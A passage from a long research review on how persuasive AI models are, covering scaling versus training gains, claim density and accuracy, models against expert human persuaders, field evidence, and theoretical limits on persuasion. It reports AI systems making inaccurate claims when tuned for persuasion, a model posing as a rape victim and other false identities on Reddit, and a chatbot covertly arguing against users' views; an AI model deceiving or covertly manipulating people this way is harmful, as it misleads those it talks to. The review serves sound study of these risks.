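The fitted slope makes it possible to express these gains as the amount of extra training compute that would be needed to match them. If ten times the compute adds 1.59 points, a gain of g points corresponds to multiplying compute by

10^(g / 1.59).

The largest gain from training in *Levers* came from a change OpenAI made to GPT-4o. The August 2024 and March 2025 versions are thought to be the same size, but the newer one was 3.50 points more persuasive in a direct comparison. At 1.59 points per tenfold increase in compute, matching that gain through scale alone would take about 160 times the compute (10^(3.50/1.59) ≈ 160).

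| Change | Gain in points | Equivalent increase in compute |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, March 2025 instead of August 2024 | 3.50 | about 160 times |
| Conversation instead of a static message (GPT-4o) | 2.94 | about 70 times |
| Reward-model selection, open models | 2.32 | about 29 times |
| Information prompt instead of the basic one | 2.29 | about 28 times |
| Reward-model selection, commercial models | 0.63 | about 2.5 times |
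| Personal details | 0.43 | about 1.9 times |

The figure of 160 is very uncertain because the slope is in the exponent, where a small error changes the result a lot. With a slope of 2.13 points, the upper end of the 95% interval, the same gain corresponds to about 44 times the compute. With a slope of 1.07 points, the lower end, it corresponds to about 1,900 times. The slope for open models alone gives about 80 times. The slope for commercial models, the relevant group for GPT-4o, gives tens of billions of times, which suggests that the conversion isn't valid for that group.

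The conversion also requires extending the line beyond the data. GPT-4o's training used an estimated 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, so 160 times as many would be about 6 × 10²⁷, or 13 times the estimate for Grok-3, the largest model in the study. The line might bend before that point, as it may for static messages. The compute figures for the existing commercial models are also outside estimates.

Finally, the comparison somewhat favors training, because it sets the largest gain from training against the average gain from size. Not every change in a developer's training will make a model more persuasive, and outsiders don't know what OpenAI changed in this case. The data support a more modest claim, that training can change the persuasiveness of a model of fixed size by more than the expected effect of a tenfold increase in compute.

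### More claims or better ones?

Most of the changes that increased persuasion in *Levers* also increased claim density, the number of fact-checkable claims per conversation. The newer GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation with the information prompt, compared with fewer than 10 with other prompts. Across the eight prompts, each additional claim was associated with 0.30 more points of persuasion. Claim density accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasive effect across all conditions, and 75% among the commercial models.

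This doesn't prove that the claims caused the persuasion. The researchers assigned prompts at random, but a prompt that asks for evidence also changes a conversation's tone, length and structure. Chen and colleagues had a language model rate from 1 to 5 how much each conversation relied on sources and numbers, and found no link with attitude change, though such a rating is a different measure from a count of claims. The strongest link was with urging people to act, for example by signing a petition. That might be an effect of persuasion, since a chatbot may suggest a petition only once the person agrees. In their later experiments with expert humans, Hackenburg and colleagues again found that the number of claims strongly predicted persuasion, for both people and models.

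Selection by the reward model looks like an exception. It added only 1.15 claims per conversation to the open models' output. At 0.30 points per claim, we would expect those extra claims to add about 0.35 points, roughly 15% of the 2.32-point gain from selection. The rest may have come from better claims, better timing or a better fit with what the person had just written.

This estimate is rough, because the 0.30 comes from comparing prompts, and an extra claim may persuade more in a conversation that has few claims. But it is a hint that training on people's reactions can improve the quality of a message as well as the amount of information in it. Comparing selected and unselected replies of the same length would test this directly.

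### The cost in accuracy

Hackenburg and colleagues used a language model with web search to check 466,769 claims from the *Levers* conversations, after confirming on a sample that its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers. It rated 81% of the claims as more accurate than not. The changes that made models more persuasive usually lowered that share:

| Change | Effect on persuasion | Effect on the share of accurate claims |
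|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, March 2025 instead of August 2024 | +3.50 points | −12.5 points |
| Information prompt, newer GPT-4o | Increase | From 78% to 62% |
| Reward-model selection, open models | +2.32 points | −2.2 points |
| Copying successful conversations, open models | +0.26 points, not significant | +4.9 points |

The effect on accuracy varies a great deal. Selection raised persuasion by more than 2 points and lowered accuracy by about 2 points, while the newer GPT-4o was much less accurate than the old one. Copying made the open models more accurate but not clearly more persuasive.

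To estimate what these methods could do together, the researchers trained a statistical model to predict which combinations of model, prompt, training and personal details would work best. The 500 conversations with the highest predictions moved people by 15.9 points on average, compared with 9.4 for all conversations. Among people who had disagreed at the start, the same 500 conversations produced an average shift of 26.1 points. This "maximal persuasion" estimate was selected from existing conversations, and nobody built and tested a single system to produce it.

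Those conversations contained 22.5 claims on average, of which 30.0% were inaccurate (29.7% in the preprint), compared with 5.6 claims and 16.0% across all conversations. A person in one of the most persuasive conversations therefore read about seven inaccurate claims and sixteen accurate ones, compared with about one and five in an average conversation.

The evidence suggests that the false claims were a by-product of making so many claims, rather than what persuaded people. In one condition, Hackenburg and colleagues told Llama 3.1 405B to use made-up information. Its share of inaccurate claims rose by 2.5 points, and its persuasive effect fell by a statistically insignificant 0.73. This is a weak test by itself, because such a small increase in inaccuracy was unlikely to have a large effect. But across all conditions, conversations with more false claims were also no more persuasive after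 controlling for the total number of claims. In the later experiments with expert humans, accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion.

AISI's *How do AI models persuade?* suggests, as a possible explanation, that a model making more and more claims eventually runs out of facts it reliably knows. If so, a model that knows more should be able to make as many claims with fewer errors. Among the open models, the larger ones were indeed both more persuasive and more accurate. The commercial models fit the explanation less well. In the second experiment, more than 30% of GPT-4.5's claims were inaccurate, roughly the same share as for the 8-billion-parameter Llama and about 13 percentage points more than for GPT-3.5, a much smaller model released over two years earlier.

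## Have current models already passed the best human persuaders?

In text conversations with strangers, current models have passed the best human persuaders that researchers have recruited. The evidence comes from four experiments that Hackenburg and colleagues ran between October 2025 and May 2026 for *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. In 18,978 conversations, a human or a model tried to change the minds of 6,923 people.

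Three of the experiments measured attitudes. Each participant rated one of ten British policy proposals, chatted by text with a persuader, and rated the proposal again. A typical conversation had six exchanges and took 14 minutes. Participants were randomly assigned a human or a model without being told which. The six models included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. All six used the information prompt, the most successful one in the *Levers* experiments.

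| Human persuaders | Number | Preparation | Hourly pay | Persuasive effect | Models' lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 132 | None | £12 | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 87 | 4 days' notice, 3 hours of practice | £24 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 7 days' notice | £140 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 21 days' notice, 8 paid hours of research, 1.5 hours of practice | £30 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
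| The same debaters after coaching | 43 | About 8 more hours, with a coaching tool | £30 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

Every human group except the random members of the public competed for prizes of £250 to £1,000. The tournament winners and debaters also earned a per-conversation bonus that rose with their effect relative to the models'. The tournament winners were roughly the top tenth of 1,154 competitors. The canvassers came from a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers. All the debaters had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The debaters chose the ten proposals they expected to argue best, and the models led on all ten.

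Hackenburg and colleagues coached the debaters with a tool built around the models that had beaten them. The debaters could chat with a model, read its prompt, see how far each of their own past conversations had moved the other person, and look up what the model would have written at any point. Afterwards they wrote 19% more words per message and made 54% more checkable claims. Their persuasive effect rose by only 1.0 point, which was not statistically significant.

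The models' leads of 4.6 points over uncoached debaters and 4.1 over coached ones make coaching look even less useful than it was, because they have different baselines. The first uses the models' average over three experiments, and the second uses only the models in the coaching experiment. If we compare each group of debaters with the models in its own experiment, the models' lead falls from 6.0 points without coaching to 4.1 with it.

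Averages could hide a few people who beat the models, so Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated an effect for each persuader. The highest of the 318 estimates, for a coached debater, was 9.9 points, 4.0 below the models. But a debater held only about 20 conversations in each experiment, too few to judge anyone precisely, so the analysis adjusted each estimate towards the average for that person's group. Without that adjustment, three estimates were significantly above the models' average, fewer than the 16 or so that chance could produce. Someone in the sample may have been as good as the models, but such people must be rare.

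The debaters' titles make the experiments look like a better test of the best human persuaders than they were. On average, the elite debaters moved people only about a point further than amateurs who had done well in an online tournament, and canvassers who had had thousands of conversations did no better than those amateurs. Apparently their expertise doesn't transfer well to a short typed chat with a stranger. Linch's example of peak ability is Bill Clinton discussing politics face to face, and nobody has compared a model with that. Hackenburg and colleagues themselves say that salespeople, negotiators and politicians might do better, as might anyone the audience already knows and trusts.

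Their wording has become more cautious too. The first version, from June 2026, described models as more capable than "the most prepared, incentivized, and expert humans we could recruit". Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark repeated that line in his newsletter, Import AI (2026). The revised version claims only that the models outperformed the study's experts in text conversation.

### Human length and human speed

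Before coaching, the debaters wrote 54 words per reply and took about 95 seconds, while the models wrote 294 words and answered in under a second. To find out how much this mattered, Hackenburg and colleagues added a length-matched comparison to the coaching experiment. They delayed some of the models' replies by an average of 92 seconds and told those models to write about as much as a debater.

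Models follow a word limit only loosely, so the researchers corrected the limit every day. If E is the average length they wanted, M the model's average so far, and p the share of the planned conversations already complete, the new limit was

(E − p × M) / (1 − p).

Suppose the goal is 51 words and the model has averaged 60 over the first half of the experiment. The limit for the second half is then (51 − 0.5 × 60) / 0.5 = 42 words, which would bring the overall average to 51. In practice the models averaged 55 words overall.

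With these restrictions, the models' lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The difference was 0.0 points, with a 95% interval from −1.7 to +1.6.

| Persuader | Words per reply | Delay | Exchanges | Claims per conversation | Effect compared with unrestricted models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted models | 294 | Under 1 second | 6.5 | About 37 | – |
| Restricted models | 55 | 92 seconds | 6.4 | About 12 | −4.2 points |
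| Coached debaters | 59 | 110 seconds | 4.7 | Between 4 and 5 | −4.1 points |

This is the most important result so far for the idea of an imitation ceiling. If the models had found arguments or phrasings beyond what people can produce, they should have kept some of their lead at 55 words a reply, but they only matched the best humans in the study. They may even have been less persuasive per word, because people stayed longer in conversations with the restricted models. Multiplying the averages gives about 350 words per conversation for the restricted models and 280 for the coached debaters, who had the same effect.

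The restricted models still had an effect of about 9.7 points, which was larger than the effects of the canvassers, the tournament winners and the debaters before coaching. These comparisons are rough because those groups took part in other experiments. But even without their speed, the models seem to write about as persuasively as the best people in the study, which is roughly what we would expect if there were an imitation ceiling.

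Some of the models' advantage in throughput came from the rules of the experiment. Hackenburg and colleagues disabled copying and pasting to keep AI-written text out of the humans' messages, and the humans couldn't type while they waited for an answer. A campaign worker with a file of prepared paragraphs could send far more than 54 words at a time. People also speak much faster than the 34 words a minute that the debaters typed, so the models' lead might be smaller in a spoken conversation.

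### Was it the number of claims?

Hackenburg and colleagues attribute the models' advantage to the amount of information they can deliver. Participants' ratings fit this explanation. Restricting the models took about 12 points on a 100-point scale off the ratings for argument strength and for how much people felt they had learned, and about half as much off the ratings for feeling understood and for enjoyment. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the logarithm of the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect.

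Neither finding proves that the claims caused the persuasion. The restriction changed length and delay together, so the experiment can't separate their effects. A long wait might bore people, or give them time to think of objections, whatever the message contains. The 89% is a correlation between 13 averages, and groups that make more claims also differ in other ways. If the number of claims does matter, it could be because each claim adds a little, because a longer list may be more likely to include the one argument a particular person cares about, or because people take a long list as a sign of a strong case.

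The restricted models made about 12 claims per conversation and the coached debaters fewer than five, yet they were equally persuasive, so the number of claims can't be all that matters. When Hackenburg and colleagues compared humans and models at equal numbers of claims, the humans were 0.9 points less persuasive with the restricted models left out and 1.4 points more persuasive with them included. Neither difference was statistically significant, but the change of direction suggests that the debaters were more persuasive per claim than the restricted models.

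There are at least two possible reasons for the tie at human length. People may be better at choosing the claim that suits the moment. Or the models may write poorly under a tight word limit because nobody had trained them to persuade in 50 words. If the second reason is right, training for short replies could lift the models above the debaters even at human length, so the tie doesn't show that the limit is permanent.

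Separate research also casts doubt on the importance of quantity. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) asked people to describe a conspiracy theory they believed, and had a GPT-4 model argue against it. They changed one feature of the conversation at a time. Telling the model to be as brief as possible roughly halved the length of its replies but did not detectably reduce the loss of belief. Telling it to persuade without facts or reasoning was the only change that substantially weakened the effect. In a second experiment, with GPT-5.2, a single message that answered the person's stated reasons compared well with a whole conversation.

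Persuasion therefore required facts here, but not a great many of them. The result doesn't contradict the throughput explanation outright. Halving a reply is a much milder restriction than cutting it to less than a fifth, and the experiment was only large enough to reliably detect a loss of about half the effect or more. The task also differs. Someone who explains why they think the moon landings were faked tells the model which facts are relevant, while someone with a vague opinion on a tax does not, so the model may need to try more arguments. Both sets of results fit Costello and colleagues' conclusion that people might do as well as AI if they could supply comparable evidence.

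### Donations, and the effect months later

Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, found that conversations with AI increase actions such as signing petitions, but the effects on attitudes and behaviour were uncorrelated. AI could therefore outperform human persuaders at changing one without outperforming them at changing the other.

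The fourth experiment with expert humans tested behaviour directly. Each participant received a £1 bonus and, after a conversation, could give any part of it to Save the Children. The human persuaders were 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the same charity. Claude Opus 4.6, instructed to explain what a donation achieves in practice, raised average donations by 21.3 pence compared with a control group, while the canvassers raised them by 6.6 pence.

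That is more than three times the canvassers' effect, but the ratio is uncertain because the canvassers' effect could plausibly have been anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 pence. The estimated difference of 14.7 pence is much more precise, with an interval from 11.3 to 18.1. Linch considers the result overstated because giving away part of a £1 bonus may be a poor guide to real donations. That objection seems fair about the size of the effect, but it doesn't explain why the canvassers did so much worse when asking the same people for the same money.

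In September 2026 Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again. Among the 2,782 who re-rated their attitudes 5 to 10 months after the conversation, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The humans' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was no longer distinguishable from zero. The models' remaining lead of 1.5 points was statistically significant. After four and a half months, neither the model nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating.

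Most of the persuasive effect wears off, whether the persuader is a model or a human. The models' effect didn't fade faster than the humans', which counts against the suspicion that participants had merely been overwhelmed by text or had told the researchers what they wanted to hear. Because the effect fades, a 13-point shift helps a campaign far more the day before a vote than the previous winter.

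### Single messages

Static messages are a better test of the writing itself because typing faster gives no advantage. There is little evidence that models have passed skilled humans at writing them.

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven studies comparing models with people, with 17,422 participants in total. The combined estimate was a Hedges' g of 0.02 in the models' favour, with an interval from −0.05 to 0.09. Hedges' g is the difference between the two averages divided by the standard deviation, with a small correction for sample size. If opinions on a 100-point scale had a standard deviation of 25 points, the models would lead by half a point, and the interval would run from about one point behind to about two points ahead.

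Results varied widely across the seven studies, so this average hides real differences. Seven of their 12 comparisons used static messages, and none of those seven involved a model newer than GPT-4. When Hölbling and colleagues analysed format, topic and model together, models did about half a standard deviation worse relative to humans with static messages than in conversation. But format on its own made almost no difference, and fitting five such factors to 12 results can easily produce patterns from noise.

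One of the seven, Bai, Voelkel and colleagues' *LLM-Generated Messages Can Persuade Humans on Policy Issues*, shows that even old models, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, could write messages that moved opinions on subjects as divisive as a ban on assault weapons. But the later study of 24 models found none that significantly beat the human messages.

Professional advertising would be a more demanding standard. In August 2025, Chen and colleagues compared chatbots with real campaign video advertisements lasting 30 to 60 seconds. On whether illegal immigrants should qualify for cheaper in-state college tuition, the chatbots raised support by 20.3 percentage points and the advertisement by 13.5. On the minimum wage, the chatbots moved 13.6% of people and an advertisement about 5.9%. The minimum wage comparison is weaker because a technical fault replaced the advertisement with a blank page, so the researchers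 adjusted a figure from an earlier study instead.

These results show that a conversation with a chatbot can persuade people more than an advertisement, but not that models write better than advertisers. The chatbots could answer questions and wrote a median of 614 words, while a narrator has time for perhaps 150 words in a minute. A fair test of the writing would give a model and a professional the same reader, topic and word count, and none of these experiments did that with a current model.

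The closest thing to a contest between writers comes from r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to change it. Linch describes two tests with GPT-4o. In OpenAI's own test, paid raters judged the model's arguments and placed it at about the 78th percentile of human contributors. Researchers in Zurich then posted the model's comments on the forum without telling anyone, and the model changed minds often enough to put it at the 98th percentile of users.

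Lying accounts for part of the second figure, which seems to put the model ahead of nearly everyone. The model posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. An honest writer can't make up such stories, so the comparison doesn't isolate skill with words. Linch gives the test extra weight because of the lying, since people who use AI to manipulate others won't follow an ethics committee's rules either. The model also competed against ordinary forum users, who are much less skilled than the best writers alive.

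### Outside the laboratory

*Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) found almost no sign of AI persuasion in the American midterm elections of 2026, where one might expect to see its effects if models out-persuade experts. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements, about 90% of it on the Republican side. The Republicans lost badly and, in key races, did about four points worse than the polls had predicted, whereas effective late persuasion should have helped them do better. Tadepalli adds that none of the five foreign influence operations in OpenAI's first report on the subject drew much engagement from real people, and several used ChatGPT to reply to their own posts because nobody else was replying.

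Tadepalli's explanation is that experiments test "easy-mode persuasion". Participants have agreed to pay attention, they treat the model as a trustworthy source, and they may not hold their opinions strongly. A canvasser first has to keep people from closing the door. Simon makes the same point about attention, and considers getting it harder than being persuasive.

The election results are weak evidence about persuasive ability, because AI-generated advertisements lack the conversation that gave models their lead, and polls can be wrong for many reasons. The figures on text messages are more informative. Vector Political, a Democratic firm, told CBS News for *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* that more than 3 million texts had led to over 35,000 conversations. If every text went to a different voter and every conversation had the full laboratory effect of 12.9 points, the average shift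 among everyone contacted would be 12.9 × 35,000 / 3,000,000, or about 0.15 points. No poll could detect a shift that small, so the lack of a visible effect from such campaigns doesn't show that the laboratory results are wrong. It does support Tadepalli and Simon's view of what limits the impact.

Cost estimates lead to a similar conclusion. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) considered both getting people to receive a message and getting them to accept it. According to Simon, they estimated that AI persuasion costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning. The saving is useful but much smaller than the price of generating text would suggest, because most of the expense is in reaching people.

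Campaigns also haven't used models the way that worked best in experiments. A consultant told CBS News that their use of the models was still experimental. Convos.ai, another supplier, restricts its agents to campaign-approved material, which limits the facts they can use. Vector trains its agents in deep canvassing, which did worse than the basic prompt in the *Levers* experiments. Better methods might make each conversation more persuasive, but they wouldn't make more people answer the text.

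The laboratory evidence addresses the strength of people's opinions better than Tadepalli suggests. Among participants who initially opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to a model, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to various groups of humans. Trust is a more serious problem. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had 2,144 Americans discuss one of their economic misconceptions with ChatGPT. A short warning that the model was biased against their party reduced persuasion by 28%, and people argued back more. In a real campaign, the other side would supply such warnings. Still, most of the effect remained, and *Just the Facts* found that telling people in advance that the model aimed to change their minds did not noticeably weaken the effect.

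Linch, who wrote for the research organisation Forethought, places current AI somewhere between the median human and the median professional, well below what the experiments alone imply. The estimate covers persuasion in Linch's broad sense, not just written argument, and Linch deliberately gives more weight to the apparent lack of real-world impact than to the experiments. Impact depends on access, trust and the operator's competence as well as the model's skill, so it is a reasonable guide to present danger but a poor guide to how well a model writes.

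The most direct measurement of the gap comes from an experiment in everyday use. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. For eight weeks, one group used a chatbot that argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up, without revealing that it was doing so. Another used an ordinary chatbot. The third used the ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

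Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while a single open conversation moved them by 0.36, more than ten times as far. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, the shifts were 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot can't force its users into the kind of conversation that persuades them.

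The open conversation confirms that the models could persuade these people. The covert chatbot lacked the opportunity, since most people rarely discuss economic policy with a chatbot, and an argument slipped into an answer about something else has little room for evidence. The finding is therefore reassuring about hidden bias on subjects that users seldom raise, but less so on subjects they raise often, or for people who go to a chatbot to talk politics. Even a shift of one percentage point would mean half a million changed answers among 50 million users, if the estimate held for them. The experiment also didn't test whether repeated open conversations over months could renew the effect each time before it fades.

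## How much room is there above the best human persuaders?

A change in design or training can only help if there are better messages to find. Any careful adult can play noughts and crosses perfectly, so no machine can beat one, but the best chess programs are far better than any person. If persuasion is more like noughts and crosses, the audience sets the limit, and a new network or training method would hardly raise it. Hackenburg and colleagues take this possibility seriously in *Levers*, citing influential theories that human psychology strictly limits how far anyone can be persuaded.

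### A limit for rational audiences

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) proved that there is a limit to persuasion when the audience is perfectly rational. Its example is a prosecutor who wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. The judge wants to convict only the guilty, so convicts when the probability of guilt is at least 50%. Both initially put that probability at 30%. The prosecutor decides which witnesses to call and which tests to order, but has to report the results honestly, and the judge knows how the prosecutor designed the investigation.

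Suppose 30 of 100 defendants are guilty and 70 are innocent. The judge acquits all of them without an investigation, and convicts only the 30 guilty ones after a perfect investigation. The prosecutor does best with a partly informative investigation, which points to guilt for all 30 guilty defendants and 30 of the innocent ones, and clears the other 40. Half of the defendants it points to are guilty, which is just enough for the judge to convict, so the judge convicts 60 defendants while knowing that only 30 are guilty.

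No honest strategy can do better. Averaged over the possible results, the judge's belief after the investigation must equal the belief before it, because a rational person who expected the evidence to raise their belief would have raised it already. If the judge convicts with probability p, and each conviction needs a belief of at least 0.5, the average belief is at least 0.5 × p. It must also equal 0.3, so

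0.5 × p ≤ 0.3, which gives p ≤ 0.6.

More generally, let v(μ) be the persuader's expected payoff when the audience holds belief μ. From a starting belief μ₀, the persuader can get at most V(μ₀), where V is the lowest curve that never bends upwards and never falls below v. For the prosecutor, V(μ) is 2μ up to a belief of 0.5 and 1 after that. Kamenica and Gentzkow also show that the persuader can't gain more through any other form of communication, even one that allows lying, because a rational audience takes the lies into account.

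Eloquence doesn't help against such a judge. A superhuman prosecutor would get the same 60% as a competent human who had done the arithmetic. If the persuader's payoff is the average belief, v is a straight line and the greatest possible gain is zero. Persuasion experiments measure something close to that average, yet the conversations in *Levers* moved people by 9.4 points on average. Attitudes aren't probabilities, and the models may sometimes have been arguing for the better-supported side, but shifts of that size suggest that real people don't meet the theorem's conditions.

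### Where real readers differ

The theory's most important condition is that the audience knows how the persuader chose the evidence. Kamenica's (2019) review of the field defines the theory's decision-makers as people who understand how the information was generated. But someone reading a message with ten true facts usually doesn't know what the writer left out. If the judge mistook the prosecutor's investigation for a perfectly accurate one, the prosecutor could design it to point to guilt every time and win every case.

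*Bayesian persuasion with heterogeneous priors*, by Alonso and Câmara, analyses the case where people also start from different beliefs. Suppose that half of the defendants were really guilty but the judge still believed that only 30% were. The same investigation would then point to guilt for all the guilty defendants and three-sevenths of the innocent ones, so the judge would convict about 71% of the time. Honest information can therefore move a whole audience in one direction if the audience starts out badly informed, which may partly explain why messages full of facts work well.

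Persuaders don't know exactly what it takes to convince someone. Robertson studied a judge who is averse to losses, and found that persuasion becomes impossible if the prosecutor underestimates the aversion. For example, if 30% of defendants are guilty and the judge convicts only when at least 60% sure of guilt, a prosecutor who knows this can still win up to 0.3 / 0.6 = 50% of cases. One who designs the investigation for a 50% threshold wins none. A better model of the listener would help the prosecutor reach that 50% limit, but not exceed it.

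In a simple version of Kamenica and Gentzkow's model, a lobbyist facing a rational politician should fund either a fully revealing study or no study. Yet they note that studies paid for by an industry often seem to favour it, and suggest that one possible reason is that the intended audience isn't fully rational. A superhuman persuader could exploit the same weakness, and the theorem doesn't limit how much it could gain by doing so.

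### How much campaign messages differ

For real audiences, we have to estimate the room from data. The spread of effects across messages is a useful clue, because if every message had the same effect, there would be nothing to gain from a better one. *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) measured this spread using an archive from Swayable, a company that tests advertisements for campaigns. The archive covers 146 experiments from the American elections of 2018 and 2020, in which more than 500,000 people watched either one of 617 video advertisements for Democratic candidates or an unrelated video. It was complete, so campaigns couldn't leave out advertisements that had failed.

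Measured effects vary partly by chance, and Hewitt and colleagues estimated how much of the variation was real. The last column below adds a calculation from their figures that assumes the true effects follow a bell curve. The best of 100 advertisements would then be about 2.5 standard deviations above the average.

| Elections | Average effect on vote choice, in points | Standard deviation of true effects | Expected effect of the best of 100 |
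|---|---|---|---|
| Below the presidency, 2018 | 2.27 | 1.42 | 5.8 |
| Below the presidency, 2020 | 1.18 | 0.47 | 2.4 |
| Presidency, 2020 | 0.85 | 0.34 | 1.7 |

A perfect judge choosing from 100 advertisements would thus roughly double the average effect. Choosing from a million would raise the presidential figure only to about 2.5 points. The individual debaters and canvassers in the experiments with expert humans also seemed to differ little in persuasiveness. But people made all of these advertisements, and a machine might produce kinds that no campaign has tried. These estimates also assume a bell curve, and a few rare messages could be far better than it predicts.

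Some of this room is unused because people are bad at identifying the more persuasive messages. Hewitt and colleagues had assistants code each advertisement for features such as tone, messenger, emotion and use of facts, but almost none of these predicted success consistently from one set of elections to the next. The main features together explained between none and 39% of the variation in effects on vote choice, according to the corrected figures in *Errata for How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters*. In a study described in Yale University's *Political pros no better than public in predicting which messages persuade* (2024), political professionals and members of the public predicted the effects of 172 messages on 21 issues, and the professionals did no better than the public. Cosmos' *No-one is good at judging spin* reports that neither group did much better than chance. Even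 the best human writers are therefore partly guessing, so a system that could predict readers' reactions would have an advantage even if it wrote no better than they do.

Hewitt and colleagues simulated how many votes that advantage would add for a Senate campaign. They assumed the campaign paid $15,000 to produce each advertisement, $2.50 for each test viewer and $200 for each vote won by untested advertising. The best plan spent 10% to 13% of the media budget on testing. With $1 million, it added 1,581 votes to the about 5,000 that untested advertising would win, a gain of 32%. With $5 million, it added 15,197 to about 25,000, a gain of 61%.

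These gains depend on the untested assumption that an advertisement twice as good in a survey is also twice as good on television. The absolute effects are certainly smaller on television. Hewitt and colleagues estimate that survey effects are about 100 times as large as effects in the field, so an advertisement that moves votes by 1.5 points in a survey would move them by about 0.015 points on television.

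### The same canvassers in different elections

Field experiments find even smaller effects in general elections, the contests campaigns care about most. Kalla and Broockman (2017), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, combined 40 existing field experiments and ran nine of their own. In the 40 existing experiments, contact within two months of a general election moved votes by an average of 0.13 percentage points, with an interval from −0.29 to 0.55. Their best guess is that such contact persuades about one voter in 800, and their most optimistic estimate is one in 175. If the best guess is right, a message twice as effective would persuade one in 400.

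A lack of skill among the persuaders can't easily explain this. Kalla and Broockman worked with a single canvassing organisation, whose staff wrote the scripts for all nine new studies. The organisation's conversations raised support for a candidate by about 11 points in Philadelphia's 2015 Democratic mayoral primary, but their average effect was indistinguishable from zero in its experiments close to the 2016 general election. The persuaders were about equally skilled both times, so most of the difference must come from the voters and their situation.

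Kalla and Broockman argue that by the end of a general election, voters have heard both sides and most choose based on the candidates' parties, so one more argument adds little. Effects were larger where party labels didn't help voters choose, at 3.2 points for ballot measures and 4.5 for primaries, although the interval for primaries includes zero. Contact long before a general election initially moved people by about 2.1 points, also with an interval that includes zero, but the effect had disappeared in the few studies that measured it again later.

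The policy questions in the AI experiments are more like ballot measures than general elections, which may be one reason the models' effects were so large. The amount of room seems to depend heavily on the question, and is probably small where people have a strong cue and have heard the arguments, and larger where they know little. Kalla and Broockman say that campaigns might still develop more effective messages, so a near-zero average effect for the messages people have written doesn't prove that every possible message would fail.

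### Evolution, adaptation and noise

Evolution gives a stronger reason to think that people are hard to persuade than to think that the best human persuaders are near the limit. People who believed everything they heard would have fared badly, so natural selection should have made us hard to persuade. Some sceptics argue that selection may also have brought our ability to persuade close to the limit, because persuading others helped our ancestors win allies and mates, whereas nobody's survival depended on proving theorems. But selection acted on speech among people who mostly knew each other, not on 200-word messages to strangers, and it acted within the limits of human memory. Models already beat debaters in text conversations by supplying more facts faster than a person can.

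Another argument is that society adapts. People notice tricks, warn each other and hear from the other side, whereas a flaw in a computer program can be exploited every time until someone fixes it. The prosecutor's best strategy shows how fragile a success can be, because it leaves the judge exactly 50% sure of guilt, and the slightest new evidence of innocence would prevent a conviction. Kalla and Broockman's results also fit this argument. There is less evidence that people will learn to discount AI. Hackenburg and colleagues raise the possibility in their work on expert humans, but note that studies have not found that labelling messages as AI-generated makes them less persuasive. Warnings of political bias only partly weaken the effect.

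Noisy feedback is a more practical obstacle. A chess program learns for certain whether it won, but one reader's change of mind says little about a message. Suppose readers' answers vary by 20 points around what their party and other characteristics predict. To tell a presidential advertisement from one that is better by 0.34 points, with the usual 80% chance of detecting the difference, a campaign would need about

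2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 20² / 0.34² ≈ 54,000 viewers for each advertisement.

At $2.50 a viewer, settling each comparison would cost about $136,000. But learning doesn't require settling every comparison separately, because a reward model can pool weak evidence from many texts. Selection by such a model made the open models in *Levers* more persuasive, which shows that noise, though it makes learning expensive, doesn't set a fixed limit on it.

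### Cult leaders, simulated listeners and extra channels

People who argue that there is much more room usually cite cult leaders. These cases show that some people can be moved much further than experiments have moved them, but they don't show that a machine could do it with text. Charles Manson's followers killed for him, which is a far larger change than a few points on a survey scale. But Manson used drugs, isolation and months of personal contact on a small group of people who had chosen to stay. Many would-be leaders attract nobody, so the famous cases may owe as much to luck and a receptive audience as to skill. Cult leaders are also human, so their success raises the standard that a superhuman persuader would have to beat.

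A machine might also simulate its listener, try a thousand arguments on the simulation and use the one that works best. The example of the loss-averse judge shows why this could help. Giving models personal details has helped only slightly so far, but a short profile is much cruder than an accurate simulation. Kalla and Broockman's partner organisation also found it hard to predict who was persuadable, and had to run experiments early in the campaign to find responsive groups. Of the four estimates of its later work with those groups, only the one for the presidential race in Ohio was clearly positive, at 2.75 points.

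The last argument is that persuasion depends on more than words. The same sentence has a different effect coming from an imposing man than from a child, and AI can already produce voices, images and video. Existing evidence gives little reason to expect a large gain from these alone. The campaign advertisements already had pictures and sound. Voters could see and hear the canvassers at their door and ask them questions. Yet when Kalla and Broockman combined their own studies with earlier ones, they estimated that personal contact close to a general election moved votes by only 0.58 points, with an interval that includes zero.

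### One text, a long relationship or a mass audience

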